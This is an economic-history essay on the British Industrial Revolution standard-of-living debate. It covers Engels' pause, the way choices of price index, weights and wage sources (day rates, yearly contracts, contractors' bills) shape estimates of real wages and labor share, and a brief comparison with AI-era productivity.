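# What the Industrial Revolution Living Standards Debate Implies for Measuring Labor's Share of Income in the Age of AI

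## What was the living standards debate, and how does it bear on the labor share?

The standard of living debate is a dispute among historians and economists over whether, and when, ordinary British workers gained from the Industrial Revolution. It covers roughly 1760 to 1860, when new machines, a growing stock of capital and wider education made Britain the first industrial economy. The debate also bears on a narrower question that statisticians still argue about, the size of the labor share. This is the fraction of an economy's total income paid for work as wages, salaries and benefits. Some measures also include an estimate of what the self-employed earn from their work.

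England's raw cotton imports rose from less than 5 million pounds a year in the early 1770s to 528 million in 1841, according to figures in *Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) by the German socialist Friedrich Engels. Bradford, a wool town, grew from 29,000 people to 77,000 between 1801 and 1831. The economic historian N. F. R. Crafts estimates that income per person about doubled over the century. The living standards debate is about how much of that increase reached working people.

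### From Southey to Hartwell

The living standards debate began during the Industrial Revolution, and its participants have chosen convenient baselines from the start. In 1830 the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a polemic against the "manufacturing system" by the poet Robert Southey, who had written it as a dialogue with the ghost of Sir Thomas More. As Rule (1986) points out in *The labouring classes in early industrial England, 1750-1850*, this let Macaulay compare the workers of 1830 with the peasants of Henry VIII's reign and avoid the harder comparison with the mid-eighteenth century.

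Engels used the more recent baseline, the years before the spinning jenny of 1764. In his account, a weaver's family then rented a little land, chose its own hours and saved some money, and its material position was "far better than that of their successors". Machinery later multiplied the national wealth and destroyed the workers' small property and job security. Engels therefore claimed both that workers had become poorer than their grandparents and that the new wealth had gone to other people. The term "Engels' pause" reflects only the second claim. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, gave that name to the decades when output per worker rose while real wages barely did. On the estimates Allen uses, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose 12 percent.

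By the early twentieth century the gloomy view had a wide audience. Arnold Toynbee, who made the phrase "industrial revolution" popular in England, had called the period "as disastrous and terrible as any through which a nation ever passed". J. L. and Barbara Hammond reached much the same verdict in three successful books on the English laborer. In 1926 Sir John Clapham, an economic historian and a committed defender of the free market, set out to refute what he called "the legend" that everything had been getting worse. Clapham compared wage data with a price index by the American scholar Norman Silberling and concluded that the average laborer in England and Wales had gained 15 to 20 percent between 1795 and 1824. The Hammonds fell back on arguments about the quality of life, little of which could be measured.

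They gave up too early, because Ashton, the leading optimist of the next generation, discredited Silberling's price index, which Clapham had used. In *The Standard of Life of the Workers in England, 1790–1830*, Ashton (1949) said at the start that he believed conditions were improving, "at least after 1820", but much of the article, which Hayek (1954) reprinted in *Capitalism and the Historians*, is about how hard this is to prove. Silberling had used fifteen commodities, mostly at wholesale prices, and several were raw materials, such as wheat and raw cotton, that households did not consume directly. The index implied a consumer who paid no rent, drank no beer, and ate a lot of beef but no potatoes. If it could not measure the cost of living, Clapham's 15 to 20 percent had no support, though Rule observes that Ashton did not stress this inference.

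Ashton's own figures were limited to retail food prices that local people had recorded in Oldham and Manchester. By these figures, the staple diet cost about 15 percent more in 1831 than in 1791. Any improvement in living standards therefore had to come from higher money wages or cheaper goods outside that diet, such as clothing. Ashton's "guess" was that the workers who shared in economic progress outnumbered those who did not, such as handloom weavers and seasonal farm workers.

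*Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, by the economist Clark Nardinelli for Econlib, summarizes the best-known exchange, which took place in the late 1950s and early 1960s between the Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm and the optimist Max Hartwell. Hobsbawm argued that Ashton's wage evidence was inconclusive, that high unemployment might have lowered living standards before 1840, and that historians should look at what people ate. He pointed out that the number of cattle and sheep slaughtered at various markets had not kept up with population. Hartwell replied that new markets were opening, so counts at particular markets were a poor guide to the total. He also pointed to goods that became available only after 1820, including cheap cotton clothing and popular periodicals. His main argument was that, with average income rising, workers could get poorer only if unemployment or inequality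 rose by an implausible amount.

The strength of that argument about shares depends on how fast average income grows. It is strong over the whole century from 1760 to 1860. The poorest 65 percent of the population saw their share of total income fall from about 29 percent to about 25 percent, but average income doubled, so theirs still rose by more than 70 percent. The argument is much weaker for the fifty years from 1790 to 1840, when growth of 0.3 percent a year added up to about 16 percent. If the same group's share had fallen to 86 percent of its starting level, that would have cancelled the whole gain. Nardinelli, who makes both calculations, concludes that the optimists are right about the long run and leaves the shorter period open.

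Some pessimists also argued that industrialization needs investment, which leaves less for consumption across the economy. This argument seems weak for Britain. Rule puts investment at around 5 percent of national income at the beginning and around 10 percent by 1840. Consumption's share would then have fallen from 95 percent to 90, a loss of about a twentieth, which even slow growth could offset. Higher investment could not explain fifty years of stagnation unless the distribution of consumption also changed.

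The results also depended heavily on the dates chosen. The historian Harold Perkin used the common indices to compare real wages between different pairs of years. They rose by 85 percent from 1800 to 1850, the period Hartwell had chosen, but by 17 to 24 percent from 1790 to 1840 and 33 to 50 percent from 1790 to 1845. The year 1800 was one of acute food shortage, so almost anything measured from it looks like progress. Michael Flinn, who called it "a most unwise choice", tried to avoid this problem in the 1970s by averaging over five-year periods. He found that the significant improvement was concentrated in the decade after the Napoleonic Wars. Other historians then showed that different five-year averages of the same data gave noticeably different price movements.

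Hardly anyone now denies that British workers ended up better off, and the dispute is mostly about when. Optimists date a clear rise in living standards to the 1820s or before. Pessimists date it to the 1840s or after, and Nardinelli, in the second edition of the Econlib article, adds that the long period of slow growth makes their case plausible for shorter periods. Later statistical work has made the disagreement more precise but has not resolved it. Koot (2012), in *The Standard of Living debate and Britain's industrial revolution*, contrasts Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's estimate that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850 with Charles Feinstein's estimate that they rose by less than 30 percent from about 1780 to the mid-1850s.

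### Wages, prices and the labor share

Competent scholars differ this widely largely because they convert pay into purchasing power in different ways. A money wage is pay in the currency of the day, unadjusted for prices. A deflator is a price index used to convert a money amount into a real one. One kind, a cost-of-living index, tracks the prices of what households buy, such as bread, rent and coal. Another, an output deflator, tracks the prices of what the economy produces, which in industrializing Britain included a great deal of cotton cloth for export. The modern GDP deflator, which covers everything in gross domestic product, is an output deflator.

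A money wage can therefore be converted into a real wage in two ways. Dividing it by a cost-of-living index gives the real consumption wage, which matters to workers because it shows what they can buy. Dividing it by the output deflator gives the real product wage, which expresses pay in units of what the economy makes and matters to employers deciding whether a worker is worth hiring.

Now write *w* for the average money wage, *L* for the number of workers, *Y* for real output and *p* for the output deflator. The wage bill is *wL*, and the money value of output, which is also the economy's total income, is *pY*. Output per worker is *Y/L*. Then:

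labor share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w/p*) / (*Y/L*)

In words, the labor share equals the real product wage divided by output per worker. It falls exactly when the product wage grows more slowly than output per worker. The consumption wage is a different matter. With *c* for the cost-of-living index,

(*w/c*) / (*Y/L*) = labor share × (*p/c*)

so if bread and rent become dearer relative to the things the economy produces, *p/c* falls, and workers' purchasing power drops behind output per worker with no change at all in the labor share.

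The labor share, *wL/pY*, is the wage bill divided by total income, both measured in money, so where a statistical office records both, calculating it requires no price index. No such accounts existed for Britain around 1800. When Ashton asked in 1949 whether workers' share of the growing national income had shrunk, the reply was that no sure answer was possible, since estimates of that income were "few and unreliable". Later historians had to reconstruct the share from wage series and estimates of real output.

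Allen, for example, multiplied a real wage by the occupied population and divided the product by real GDP. Because this real wage is a consumption wage, an error in the cost-of-living index, or an actual rise in food prices relative to other prices, could look like a shift of income from workers to owners. Allen guarded against this by also calculating the shares in money values, and found a similar trend.

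### Three meanings of an income squeeze

A squeeze on workers' income may mean that their real income falls, that it lags output per worker, or that the labor share falls. These often happen together, but each can happen alone. For example, the people of an island might make only cloth, sell it abroad, and live on imported bread. The cloth needs no bought materials, so its whole value is income.

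| Situation | Cloth per worker | Price per yard | Money wage | Price per loaf | Loaves the wage buys | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 100 yards | £1.00 | £60 | £1.00 | 60 | 60% |
| Bad year | 90 yards | £1.00 | £54 | £1.00 | 54 | 60% |
| New looms, cheap cloth | 150 yards | £0.80 | £72 | £1.00 | 72 | 60% |
| New looms, cheap cloth and bread | 150 yards | £0.80 | £66 | £0.66 | 100 | 55% |

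In the bad year, workers' real income and output per worker both fall by a tenth, and the labor share stays the same. With new looms and cheap cloth, output per worker rises by half while the wage buys only a fifth more bread. The labor share is still 60 percent, despite the slower growth in real income, because the money value of each worker's cloth has risen by the same fifth as the wage. When bread becomes cheap as well, workers receive £66 out of £120, so the labor share falls to 55 percent, even though their real income has risen by two-thirds, faster than output per worker.

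The row with cheap cloth and expensive bread resembles actual price changes in the 1820s. According to figures in Ashton's article, the export price of cotton cloth fell by about a quarter between 1821 and 1827, while the cost of the staple diet in Manchester rose by about a fifth. Part of the fall in cloth prices came from a switch to cheaper calicoes for Asian markets, and cotton was only one industry. Still, relative prices were changing fast enough in those years for the choice of deflator to change the conclusion.

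### Why the episode came back with AI

Economists who study other countries have also described the British pattern. Pamuk and van Zanden, in *Standards of Living*, call it an "early growth paradox", in which income per head rises for some decades before real wages do. The British case is interesting to anyone worried about automation because a burst of invention raised output for a working lifetime before most workers benefited much. On Allen's account, wages did later catch up.

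The economics blog Conversable Economist applied Allen's argument to the United States about ten years after his article appeared. It warned that steam power and mechanical spinning did not affect workers in the same way as information technology, and it did not forecast when or how a reversal might come. AI gave the comparison a larger audience. In a February Fortune article, *Why your boss loves AI and you hate it*, Roytburg (2026) wrote that the pause "may be happening again". By then the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson was estimating that US productivity growth in 2025 was roughly double the previous decade's trend. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute found that recent productivity gains were going to corporate profits while labor income fell as a share of GDP.

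The same analysts noted that the productivity surge began around the pandemic, before the release of ChatGPT, so AI is very unlikely to have started it. The comparison with Britain also mixes two measures. Roytburg describes the British pause as more than fifty years of stagnant pay, which concerns workers' real income, whereas the bank's evidence for the United States concerns labor's share of GDP. American workers could be losing share while their pay buys more each year, or keeping their share while higher rents cancel out their raises, and a chart of profits against wages would not show which is happening.

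## How much did the choice of price index change the history of real wages?

The evidence that real wages rose in Britain after the Napoleonic Wars depends almost entirely on the price index. Clark (2018), in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2017*, puts average earnings in England at £33.89 a year in the 1810s and £34.15 in the 1840s, almost unchanged. Clark, an optimist in the living standards debate, still finds that real earnings rose 35 percent between those decades, because the cost of living fell by about a quarter.

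### Quotations, weights and links

Historians build cost-of-living indexes from price quotations, and many of the surviving quotations come from institutions that kept their account books, such as hospitals, guilds and the royal household. These institutions paid very different prices. In London in 1827, a gallon of milk cost the Clothworkers' Guild 20 pence, the Bethlem asylum 13 and the King's Household 24. If the asylum's accounts stopped one year and a historian switched to the King's, the price of milk would seem to rise by 85 percent even if no dairy had changed what it charged. Clark uses a regression to estimate the effect of each year on the price separately from the effects of place, purchaser, quality and unit of measure. This corrects for steady differences between buyers, but not for unrecorded changes, such as a dairy starting to water its milk.

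The historian then needs weights, which are the shares of a household's budget that go to each good. The simplest formula, the Laspeyres index, takes the shares from the starting year:

price index = sum over all goods of (budget share × later price / starting price)

The weights in a price index can determine whether a real wage rises or falls. Suppose a worker's weekly pay rises from 20 shillings to 22, food prices rise 30 percent, and cloth prices halve. Three historians agree on these figures but use different household budgets to weight the prices.

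| Share spent on food | Share spent on cloth | Price index (start = 100) | Change in real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 122 | −10% |
| 75% | 25% | 110 | none |
| 60% | 40% | 98 | +12% |

The formula matters too. A geometric index, the kind Clark uses, raises each good's price ratio to the power of its budget share and multiplies the results. With 75 percent of spending on food and 25 percent on cloth, this index rises by only 2 percent, so the real wage that was flat in the table rises by 7 percent. Using this formula means assuming that families buy more of whatever becomes relatively cheap, enough to keep their spending shares constant. That seems less reasonable for a family that lives mostly on bread than for a clerk choosing between a coat and a joint of beef.

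Budgets also change over the decades, so historians use different weights for successive runs of years and multiply the runs together, which is called chaining or linking. They have to decide when the weights change and by how much. Clark, for example, gives potatoes 5 percent of spending on starchy foods in the 1780s, 10 percent from 1790 and 20 percent from 1820.

Linking raises the question of what the index is meant to measure. Economists writing on the website Economics Observatory distinguish a cost-of-goods index, which prices a representative basket, from a strict cost-of-living index, which tracks what a household would have to spend to stay equally well off. A family that gives up wheat bread for potatoes in a bad year spends less on food but probably eats worse. If the historian updates the weights after the switch, the index applies the new spending shares to later price changes,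 but it does not record that the family would have preferred bread.

### From Lindert and Williamson to Allen

The modern round of the dispute began in 1983, when Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson published new estimates of real wages from 1755 to 1851. They combined money wages for several broad groups of workers with a price index meant to reflect working-class budgets. They found that real wages grew slowly from 1781 to 1819 and then much faster. Their index of blue-collar real wages nearly doubled, from 50.19 in 1819 to 100 in 1851, according to the Econlib article.

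In 1985 Crafts criticized the price index, particularly its clothing prices, and Lindert and Williamson revised it. The rent data were also weak. They came from a few dozen cottages at Trentham in Staffordshire, too small a sample to represent a country with towns growing as fast as Bradford. Joel Mokyr found that purchases of tea and sugar had not risen along with the estimated real wage. He suggested that workers outside the sample, such as the self-employed, had done badly enough to cancel the gains of those inside it. Clark's later price series makes the discrepancy harder to explain. Tea fell from 7.7 shillings a pound in the 1820s to 4.2 in the 1850s, and sugar fell by more than a third. If wages had doubled while the price of tea fell by nearly half, people should have been drinking much more tea.

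Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, replaced both the earnings and the price series and found much slower real wage growth. The article concludes that the standard of living of a typical working-class family rose less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, after allowing for unemployment, dependants and the costs of town life. Real wages alone rose 12 percent from 1780 to 1840 in Feinstein's estimates, according to Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*. Crafts also says these estimates are fairly widely accepted and that the Bank of England's long-run dataset uses them as its preferred series.

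In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004*, Clark (2005) used building workers' wages and found no trend in real wages before 1800. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008*, Clark (2010) extended the estimates to the whole economy and concluded that real wages grew faster than output per person in the Industrial Revolution era, the reverse of Engels' pause.

Because Feinstein and Clark were so far apart, Allen (2007), in *Pessimism Preserved*, compared the sources of the weights and of each component price in their price indices. He accepted some of Clark's innovations as improvements but judged that many of the changes "degrade the price index". He then built a third index from what seemed the best components of the other two, and it was much closer to Feinstein's than to Clark's.

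Crafts compares the main estimates for 1780 to 1840, including one by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf based on the pay of people hired by the year.

| Estimate | Main difference from Feinstein | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | – | 12% |
| Allen | Price index only | 18% |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Money wages, from yearly hiring | 35% |
| Clark | Money wages and price index | 46.5% |

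Accounts of Engels' pause usually say that real wages rose 12 percent from 1780 to 1840, which is Feinstein's figure. Crafts points out that Allen's own series gives 18 percent. Allen kept Feinstein's money wages, so the gap comes entirely from the price index. It implies that Allen's index rose about 5 percent less than Feinstein's over the sixty years, a small difference for a period that included a long war. When Crafts tabulates Allen's series in five-year averages, the rise is 21 percent, so averaging changes the result by nearly as much as some of these revisions do.

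The gap between Feinstein's and Clark's estimates is harder to divide between prices and money earnings. Starting from the same level in 1780, Clark's real earnings end about 31 percent above Feinstein's. Clark reports that his money earnings rise 9 percent more than Feinstein's between the 1770s and the 1860s. The two money series differ most between 1795 and 1815, when they use very different farm wages, and move closely together after 1820. If all of that 9 percent arose between 1780 and 1840, prices account for the remaining 20 percent or so. The price index would then explain roughly two-thirds of the gap between the most pessimistic and the most optimistic of the four estimates.

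Whether workers kept up with the economy depends on which real wage series is used. Crafts, using newer data than Allen had, estimates that output per worker grew about 38 percent over the same sixty years, compared with 46 percent in Allen's *Engels' pause*. Real wages fell well behind output per worker on Feinstein's or Allen's figures, almost kept up on Humphries and Weisdorf's, and moved ahead on Clark's. These comparisons don't establish what happened to the labor share, which also requires an output deflator.

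### The items that moved the result

Until 1815 the law set the price of a London loaf by assuming a fixed yield of flour per bushel of wheat and of loaves from that flour, then adding a fixed sum for baking. Most of the bread prices that survive from before 1816 are from London. Clark does not trust them, and instead estimates the price of a loaf from the prices of wheat, labor, fuel, salt and candles. Clark calculates that London bread sold for about 8 percent less than it cost to make around 1790, and that its price rose by nearly 10 percent relative to its cost soon after the controls ended. Bakers are unlikely to have sold at a loss for years, so Clark infers that the loaf itself had changed, since coarser milling yields more loaves from the same bushel.

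Allen objected that Clark had overstated wheat's share of the cost of bread and left out the baker's management and capital. Wheat made up 92 percent of the cost in a 1767 breakdown of the Navy's baking. Clark replied with figures from the London regulations for 1797 to 1813, in which wheat still accounts for 81 percent and profit for 10. That is a fair answer about wheat, but Clark's method also treats profit as a constant tenth of the cost. If bakers widened their margins once the law stopped limiting them, customers paid more for the same loaf, and Clark's notional price leaves out the increase. A bread price calculated from wheat can therefore miss changes between the corn market and the shop, much as Silberling's wholesale prices did.

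An error in the price of bread would have a moderate effect on the price index. Clark's weights imply that bread took about 24 percent of the budget in the 1780s and 15 percent after 1820. London bread prices varied by nearly 20 percent relative to wheat between 1771 and 1869. If bread made up about a fifth of the budget, an error of that size in its price would change the whole index by about 4 percent.

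**Other food.** Giving food a larger weight in Clark's cost-of-living index, and everything else a smaller one, would change almost nothing, because Clark's food prices and the whole index both rose 30 percent between the 1780s and the 1840s. Historians often suspect optimists of giving food too little weight, but Clark's difference from the pessimists probably comes more from the price series themselves than from the share of income spent on food.

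In Clark's data, the price of cotton cloth fell 78 percent between the 1780s and the 1840s, but the clothing component of the index rose 7 percent. Cotton cloth makes up only 2 percent of that component before 1790 and 7 percent after 1820. Complete suits make up nearly half, and their price rose 35 percent. Shoe prices rose 40 percent. A working family that bought finished clothes paid for the tailor's work as well as the cloth, and spinning machines did not make tailors more productive.

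Changing these weights could change the answer considerably. If a historian moved half of the clothing budget, or about 6 percent of all spending, from suits to cotton cloth, Clark's prices would give a cost-of-living index about 10 percent lower in the 1840s and a correspondingly higher real wage. So Crafts was right to examine the clothing prices in Lindert and Williamson's index closely, although clothes took only about an eighth of a household's spending.

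During the wars with France, rents rose along with most other prices. Afterwards, food became cheaper but rents stayed high. Clark's index of house rents, with the 1860s as 100, rises from 39 in the 1780s to 85 in the 1810s and is still 84 in the 1840s. On the same scale, food prices rise from 77 to 142 and then fall to 100. An index that gives rent too little weight will therefore exaggerate the recovery in living standards after 1815.

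The index should use the rent of a dwelling of constant quality rather than the rent families actually paid, because a family can respond to high rents by taking a worse room. Clark (2002), in *Shelter from the Storm*, estimated this constant-quality rent and found that it rose substantially relative to other living costs during the Industrial Revolution. Clark thinks this is probably why housing quality seems to have declined between 1760 and 1860 even though, by Clark's own figures, real wages were rising.

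The series draws on 5,125 observations, a few hundred of them medieval. That is a small number for six centuries, but it is much stronger evidence than the cottages at Trentham. Eichholtz, Korevaar and Lindenthal (2023) have since assembled 436,000 rent observations from several European cities. They find that the ratio of wages to market rents had no trend before 1900, meaning that rents roughly kept pace with money wages over the long run. Their evidence covers much more than industrial England, but it fits Clark's finding that cheaper housing contributed nothing to the gains of the period.

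The effect of rent on the price index depends on its weight, and Clark's weight for lodging rises from 5 percent before 1820 to 11 percent after. Moving ten percentage points of the budget from food to rent would make the index about 5 percent higher by the 1840s, which is as large as the difference between Feinstein's price index and Allen's.

Better rent data for each place also can't correct for migration from cheap villages to expensive towns. When a family made this move, its higher town wage entered the national average, but an index that compares rents only within the same place didn't count its higher rent as a price increase. Measured real wages therefore rose by more than the family's purchasing power did. Feinstein's allowance for the costs of urbanization was one attempt to deal with this.

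The price of coal nearly doubled by the 1810s and then fell most of the way back, from 26 shillings a ton to 16 in the 1840s. Clark gives fuel 5 percent of the budget, so even a permanent doubling would have added only 3.5 percent to the index. But the national average obscures regional differences. Places without water transport still burned mostly wood in the eighteenth century and did not benefit from cheap coal elsewhere.

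**New goods.** Gas lighting arrived after 1815. In the 1830s, a pound of tallow candles cost 6.2 pence, and the same amount of light from gas cost 2.4 pence. A price index that adds gas at its initial price and tracks only later changes will miss the largest saving, which came when people switched from candles to gas. But before 1870 only middle-class and richer homes seem to have had gas. Clark replies that the poor benefited from lit streets, pubs and shops, and points to 54,000 gas street lamps in London by 1876. They did benefit, but street lighting is a strange thing to include in a wage deflator, since it doesn't let a laborer buy more with his wages. Including it hardly affects the result, because up to 1850 gas makes up only a tenth of the spending on light in Clark's index, and light makes up 4 percent of all spending.

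Clark's index is meant for everyone who earned income from work, including the self-employed and the middle classes, so it gives personal services up to a tenth of the budget. Clark estimated that share from workforce and income data rather than household budgets. He multiplied personal service's pay-adjusted share of the 1851 workforce, 13.1 percent, by the 64 percent of national income that went to wages, which gave about 8 percent of spending. If servants' pay kept up with average earnings, which nearly doubled in Clark's series between the 1780s and the 1840s, giving servants a tenth of the budget raises the price index by about 4 percent. Removing them would make Clark's results even more optimistic, so a pessimist has little reason to object that mill hands did not employ servants.

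### What better evidence settled, and what it didn't

Later estimates don't support Lindert and Williamson's claim that blue-collar real wages doubled between 1819 and 1851. In Crafts's table, Allen's series rises by a third between 1820 and 1850, and Clark's rises by a third between the average for the 1820s and the average for the 1850s. The dates don't match exactly, and part of the difference from Lindert and Williamson comes from money wages, but Allen, a pessimist, and Clark, an optimist, now agree closely about the later period. They disagree much more about the earlier one. Allen's series gains only 6 percent from 1780 to 1820, whereas Clark's gains 23 percent between the 1780s and the 1820s. The debate now centers on these decades, understandably, given their wartime inflation, regulated bread and disputed farm wages.

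Research on household budgets has also narrowed the dispute over weights. Horrell (2023), in *Household consumption and the consumer price index, England, 1260-1869*, reconstructed the spending of a laboring family of five at eight points over six centuries. The sources include probate inventories, the diets of people in institutions, and court valuations of stolen clothes. Horrell divided the spending into as many as 33 categories and used it to build a new chained index with changing weights.

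Before the later eighteenth century, the new index differs little from Clark's or from the cost of Allen's fixed "respectability" basket for comparing living standards across countries. Most of what ordinary households bought came directly or indirectly from farms, and farm prices tended to move together, so the weights made little difference. Then sugar, tea, coal and factory cloth gave households alternatives, and the indices diverged. Horrell concludes that a fixed basket can no longer measure the cost of living once industrialization begins. The argument is convincing about the weights, but it can't show whether Clark or Allen has the right price for bread, because Horrell took the prices from their existing series.

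Evidence might still settle the bread question. Records of how much flour went into a London loaf in 1790 and in 1820 would show whether the loaf or the baker's margin had changed. It is harder to see what document could settle whose budget the index should follow. Clark's basket suits a question about everyone who lived by work, while a laborer's basket suits the question Engels and the Hammonds asked about the poor. Crafts kept Allen's series for the main comparison and saw "no good reason" to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. That judgment concerns money wages, so the choice between the price indices remains where Allen left it in 2007.

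## Whose wages were measured, and for how much work?

Historians who use similar prices can still disagree about living standards because they measure different people's pay. Between 1780 and 1840, real earnings rose 18 percent in Allen's series and 35 percent in Humphries and Weisdorf's. Both series use prices Allen compiled, though their baskets of goods are not identical, so most of the gap probably comes from money wages.

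### From a day's pay to a year's income

Most surviving records of pay from before 1850 are day rates, largely for builders and farm laborers. Colleges, hospitals and landed estates paid for this work and kept their accounts. A man on a day rate could appear in those accounts up to 365 times a year, whereas a man on a yearly wage appears once, as Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, point out. To get from a day rate to a standard of living, a historian needs one more number:

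real annual income = day rate × days worked per year / cost of living

Few records show how many days a year people worked, so historians have usually assumed 250, which is a five-day week with two weeks' holiday. If they use the same number for every year, estimated real annual income grows exactly as fast as the real day rate.

The historian John Hatcher objected that assuming a 250-day work year means assuming employers always had that much work to offer and laborers always wanted to do it. In the Middle Ages, 250 days' pay would have made a day laborer better off than many people with land, and there is evidence that medieval workers stopped once they had earned what they needed. Scattered records suggest that some medieval workers worked about 165 days a year, and that some workers during the Industrial Revolution worked as many as 330. If those figures are right, the 250-day assumption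 overstates medieval incomes by half and understates industrial ones by about a quarter.

The day rate may also be unrepresentative. Farm rates usually come from the off-season, when pay was well below harvest pay, and some laborers received food and drink whose value the accounts omit.

### Men on yearly contracts

Humphries and Weisdorf tried to avoid counting days worked by using yearly pay instead. They collected 6,800 yearly payments to unskilled men in England between 1260 and 1850, from estate and farm accounts, diaries, memoirs and the hearings that decided which parish was responsible for a poor person. They left out London, managers and anyone whose job title implied special training, and used a regression to adjust for region and type of work.

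Most of these men also got board and lodging. Humphries and Weisdorf valued this at the cost of Allen's "respectability" basket, which provides 2,500 calories a day plus cloth, fuel, light and rent. They then divided total pay by the cost of the same basket, so that:

real income = (cash + basket) / basket = 1 + cash / basket

Board and lodging therefore counts as exactly one basket every year, whatever the employer provided. Some employers paid men cash in place of board, and these sums were mostly close to the cost of the basket or slightly above it. The assumption also matters less over time. By about 1850, cash made up 70 percent of total pay, which implies an income of about 3.3 baskets.

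On this evidence, incomes began a long rise around 1600, two centuries earlier than in the day-rate series. But an unskilled man could not support a wife and three children at the "respectable" standard on his pay alone until the nineteenth century. Humphries and Weisdorf also estimate that the labor share fell below 60 percent during early industrialization and recovered to 65 percent. They calculated the share from a consumption wage, so changes in relative prices could account for some of the fall and recovery.

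They then divided the yearly income by Clark's day rates to find how many days a day laborer would have had to work to earn as much. The number rises from fewer than 150 in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the Industrial Revolution. It matches the actual working year only if men moved freely between daily and yearly hiring until both paid the same over twelve months.

The Cambridge population history group Campop (2025) objects that wages were often sticky while prices were not, so the method is bound to produce long working years whenever prices were high. Campop also says the approach implies a constant standard of living. That is wrong about Humphries and Weisdorf, whose estimates of real income rise for two centuries, but the first objection is a real problem. Suppose a farm servant gets £8 in cash and board worth £8, and a day laborer earns 15 pence a day. The laborer needs 256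 days to match the servant's £16. If food prices rise by half and cash pay stays the same, the board is worth £12 and the laborer needs 320 days. The implied working year has grown by a quarter, though nobody has worked any longer. Prices rose steeply during the wars with France, so this effect may explain some of the very long working years estimated for that period.

A yearly contract also guarantees work, so the sample leaves out the men most exposed to unemployment. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that only about 16 percent of hired workers had such contracts by the 1850s. They tested whether this mattered by assuming that, after 1700, day laborers earned 5 percent more per year than servants to compensate for the risk. The trend barely changed. But a pessimist would suspect that day laborers fell behind servants. If they went from earning 5 percent more than servants in 1780 to 10 percent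 less in 1840, the average gain would shrink from 35 percent to about 19 percent, almost the same as Allen's.

### What London's builders received

The London builders' rates have a different defect, because many of them include money the contractor kept. Many of the rates come from Elizabeth Gilboy, who copied them in the early 1930s from the archives of Westminster Abbey, Greenwich Hospital and the Middlesex and Surrey courts. Lindert and Williamson used Gilboy's figures, as did Feinstein, so both sides of the living standards debate depend on them to some extent. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, found that most of the documents were contractors' bills, on which the day rate was the price the client paid the contractor for a mason's day.

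Large contractors took over London's public building in the seventeenth century, especially after the Great Fire of 1666. They had substantial costs that their day-work bills did not list separately. Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital typically paid 15 to 30 months late, and Greenwich cut the day-work bills of one mason, Edward Strong, by an average of 15 percent. Contractors also had to pay for foremen, yards and tools. Stephenson estimates that these costs took 19.5 to 26 percent of a day-work bill, or roughly 30 to 36 percent when a 10 percent profit for the contractor is included.

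Some direct evidence of pay also survives. Richard Jennings, the carpentry contractor at St Paul's Cathedral, told an inquiry in 1711 that he charged 15 shillings a week for each carpenter and paid them 11 on average, a margin of 27 percent. William Kempster, a mason on the same site, left pay books for parts of 1700 to 1708, and his masons' median pay was 26 pence a day. That is 21 percent below the craftsmen's rates for those years in Jeremy Boulton's London series, the standard one. For laborers at St Paul's, the gap is 32 percent.

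Contractors' margins explain only part of these gaps. Kempster charged St Paul's 30 pence for a mason's day, so his margin on the median mason was only 13 percent. The rest of the 21 percent gap is the difference between what St Paul's paid and what clients paid at the sites in Boulton's series. The cathedral also hired many laborers directly, so the 32 percent gap is mostly between direct pay at one site and contractors' charges at others. Stephenson has shown convincingly that the bills overstate pay, but how much they overstate it is less certain.

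Allen defended the day rates and also used piece rates to estimate what builders earned. In a rejoinder, *Mistaken wages*, Stephenson (2018) accepted that the piece rates were significant but denied that they could show English wages to be high by European standards. Much of this argument is about Allen's theory that expensive labor gave British inventors a reason to replace it with machines. The contractor's price may be the right one for testing that theory, because a client who paid 30 pence for a mason's day had the same reason to economize whether the mason received 30 pence or 22. In *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution*, the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus (2016) notes that lower take-home pay doesn't show what labor cost firms.

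Living standards depend on take-home pay, but a constant margin would lower only its level, not its growth. Stephenson cites evidence that nineteenth-century builders also added about 20 percent to wages, which suggests that the margin was fairly stable. But if a series used contractors' charges for the eighteenth century and actual pay for the nineteenth, a true rise from 80 to 100 would look like no rise, and correcting that error would strengthen the optimists' case.

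The bills may also exaggerate how rigid wages were, since some of the apparent rigidity in the historical record may reflect fixed billing rates rather than fixed pay. St Paul's kept its allowable rate for masons at 30 pence from 1675 until after 1711, yet in 1700–01 Kempster's masons averaged anywhere from 21 to 37 pence.

### Longer years and days without work

Court records provide evidence on working time that does not depend on wages, because witnesses often mentioned what they had been doing at a particular hour. Voth (2001), in *The Longest Years*, used six sets of these accounts, from London and the north of England, to estimate how much men worked between 1760 and 1830, and found that working hours increased considerably. Voth found that annual hours in London rose by at least a fifth between 1750 and 1800. The working day stayed at about eleven hours, excluding meals, but Londoners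 worked many more days because Monday became an ordinary working day and most holidays disappeared.

The samples are small, particularly for women. *Did women have an industrious revolution?* notes that Voth's three northern samples contain only 23, 41 and 25 women, which leaves the working time of the whole population uncertain.

Longer hours make the rise in annual earnings less impressive. If a man's real income rises 18 percent but he works 20 percent more, his hourly pay falls slightly. This is only an illustration, because the increase in London working hours began before Allen's series. But Voth also concludes that moderate gains in consumption have to be weighed against lost leisure.

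A longer working year can also make the labor share appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose that pay per day and output per day both rise by 10 percent, prices stay the same, and the working year grows from 250 days to 300. Workers keep the same share of output. But a historian who still multiplies the day rate by 250 will find that annual pay rose 10 percent while annual output per worker rose 32 percent, so a labor share of 60 percent will seem to have fallen to 50 percent.

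Humphries and Weisdorf think something like this happened with Engels' pause. They describe Allen's incomes as inferred from day rates. But Crafts says that Feinstein's series, and therefore Allen's, measures earnings and can properly be compared with output. If Crafts is right, the longer working year explains the pause only to the extent that Feinstein missed the extra days.

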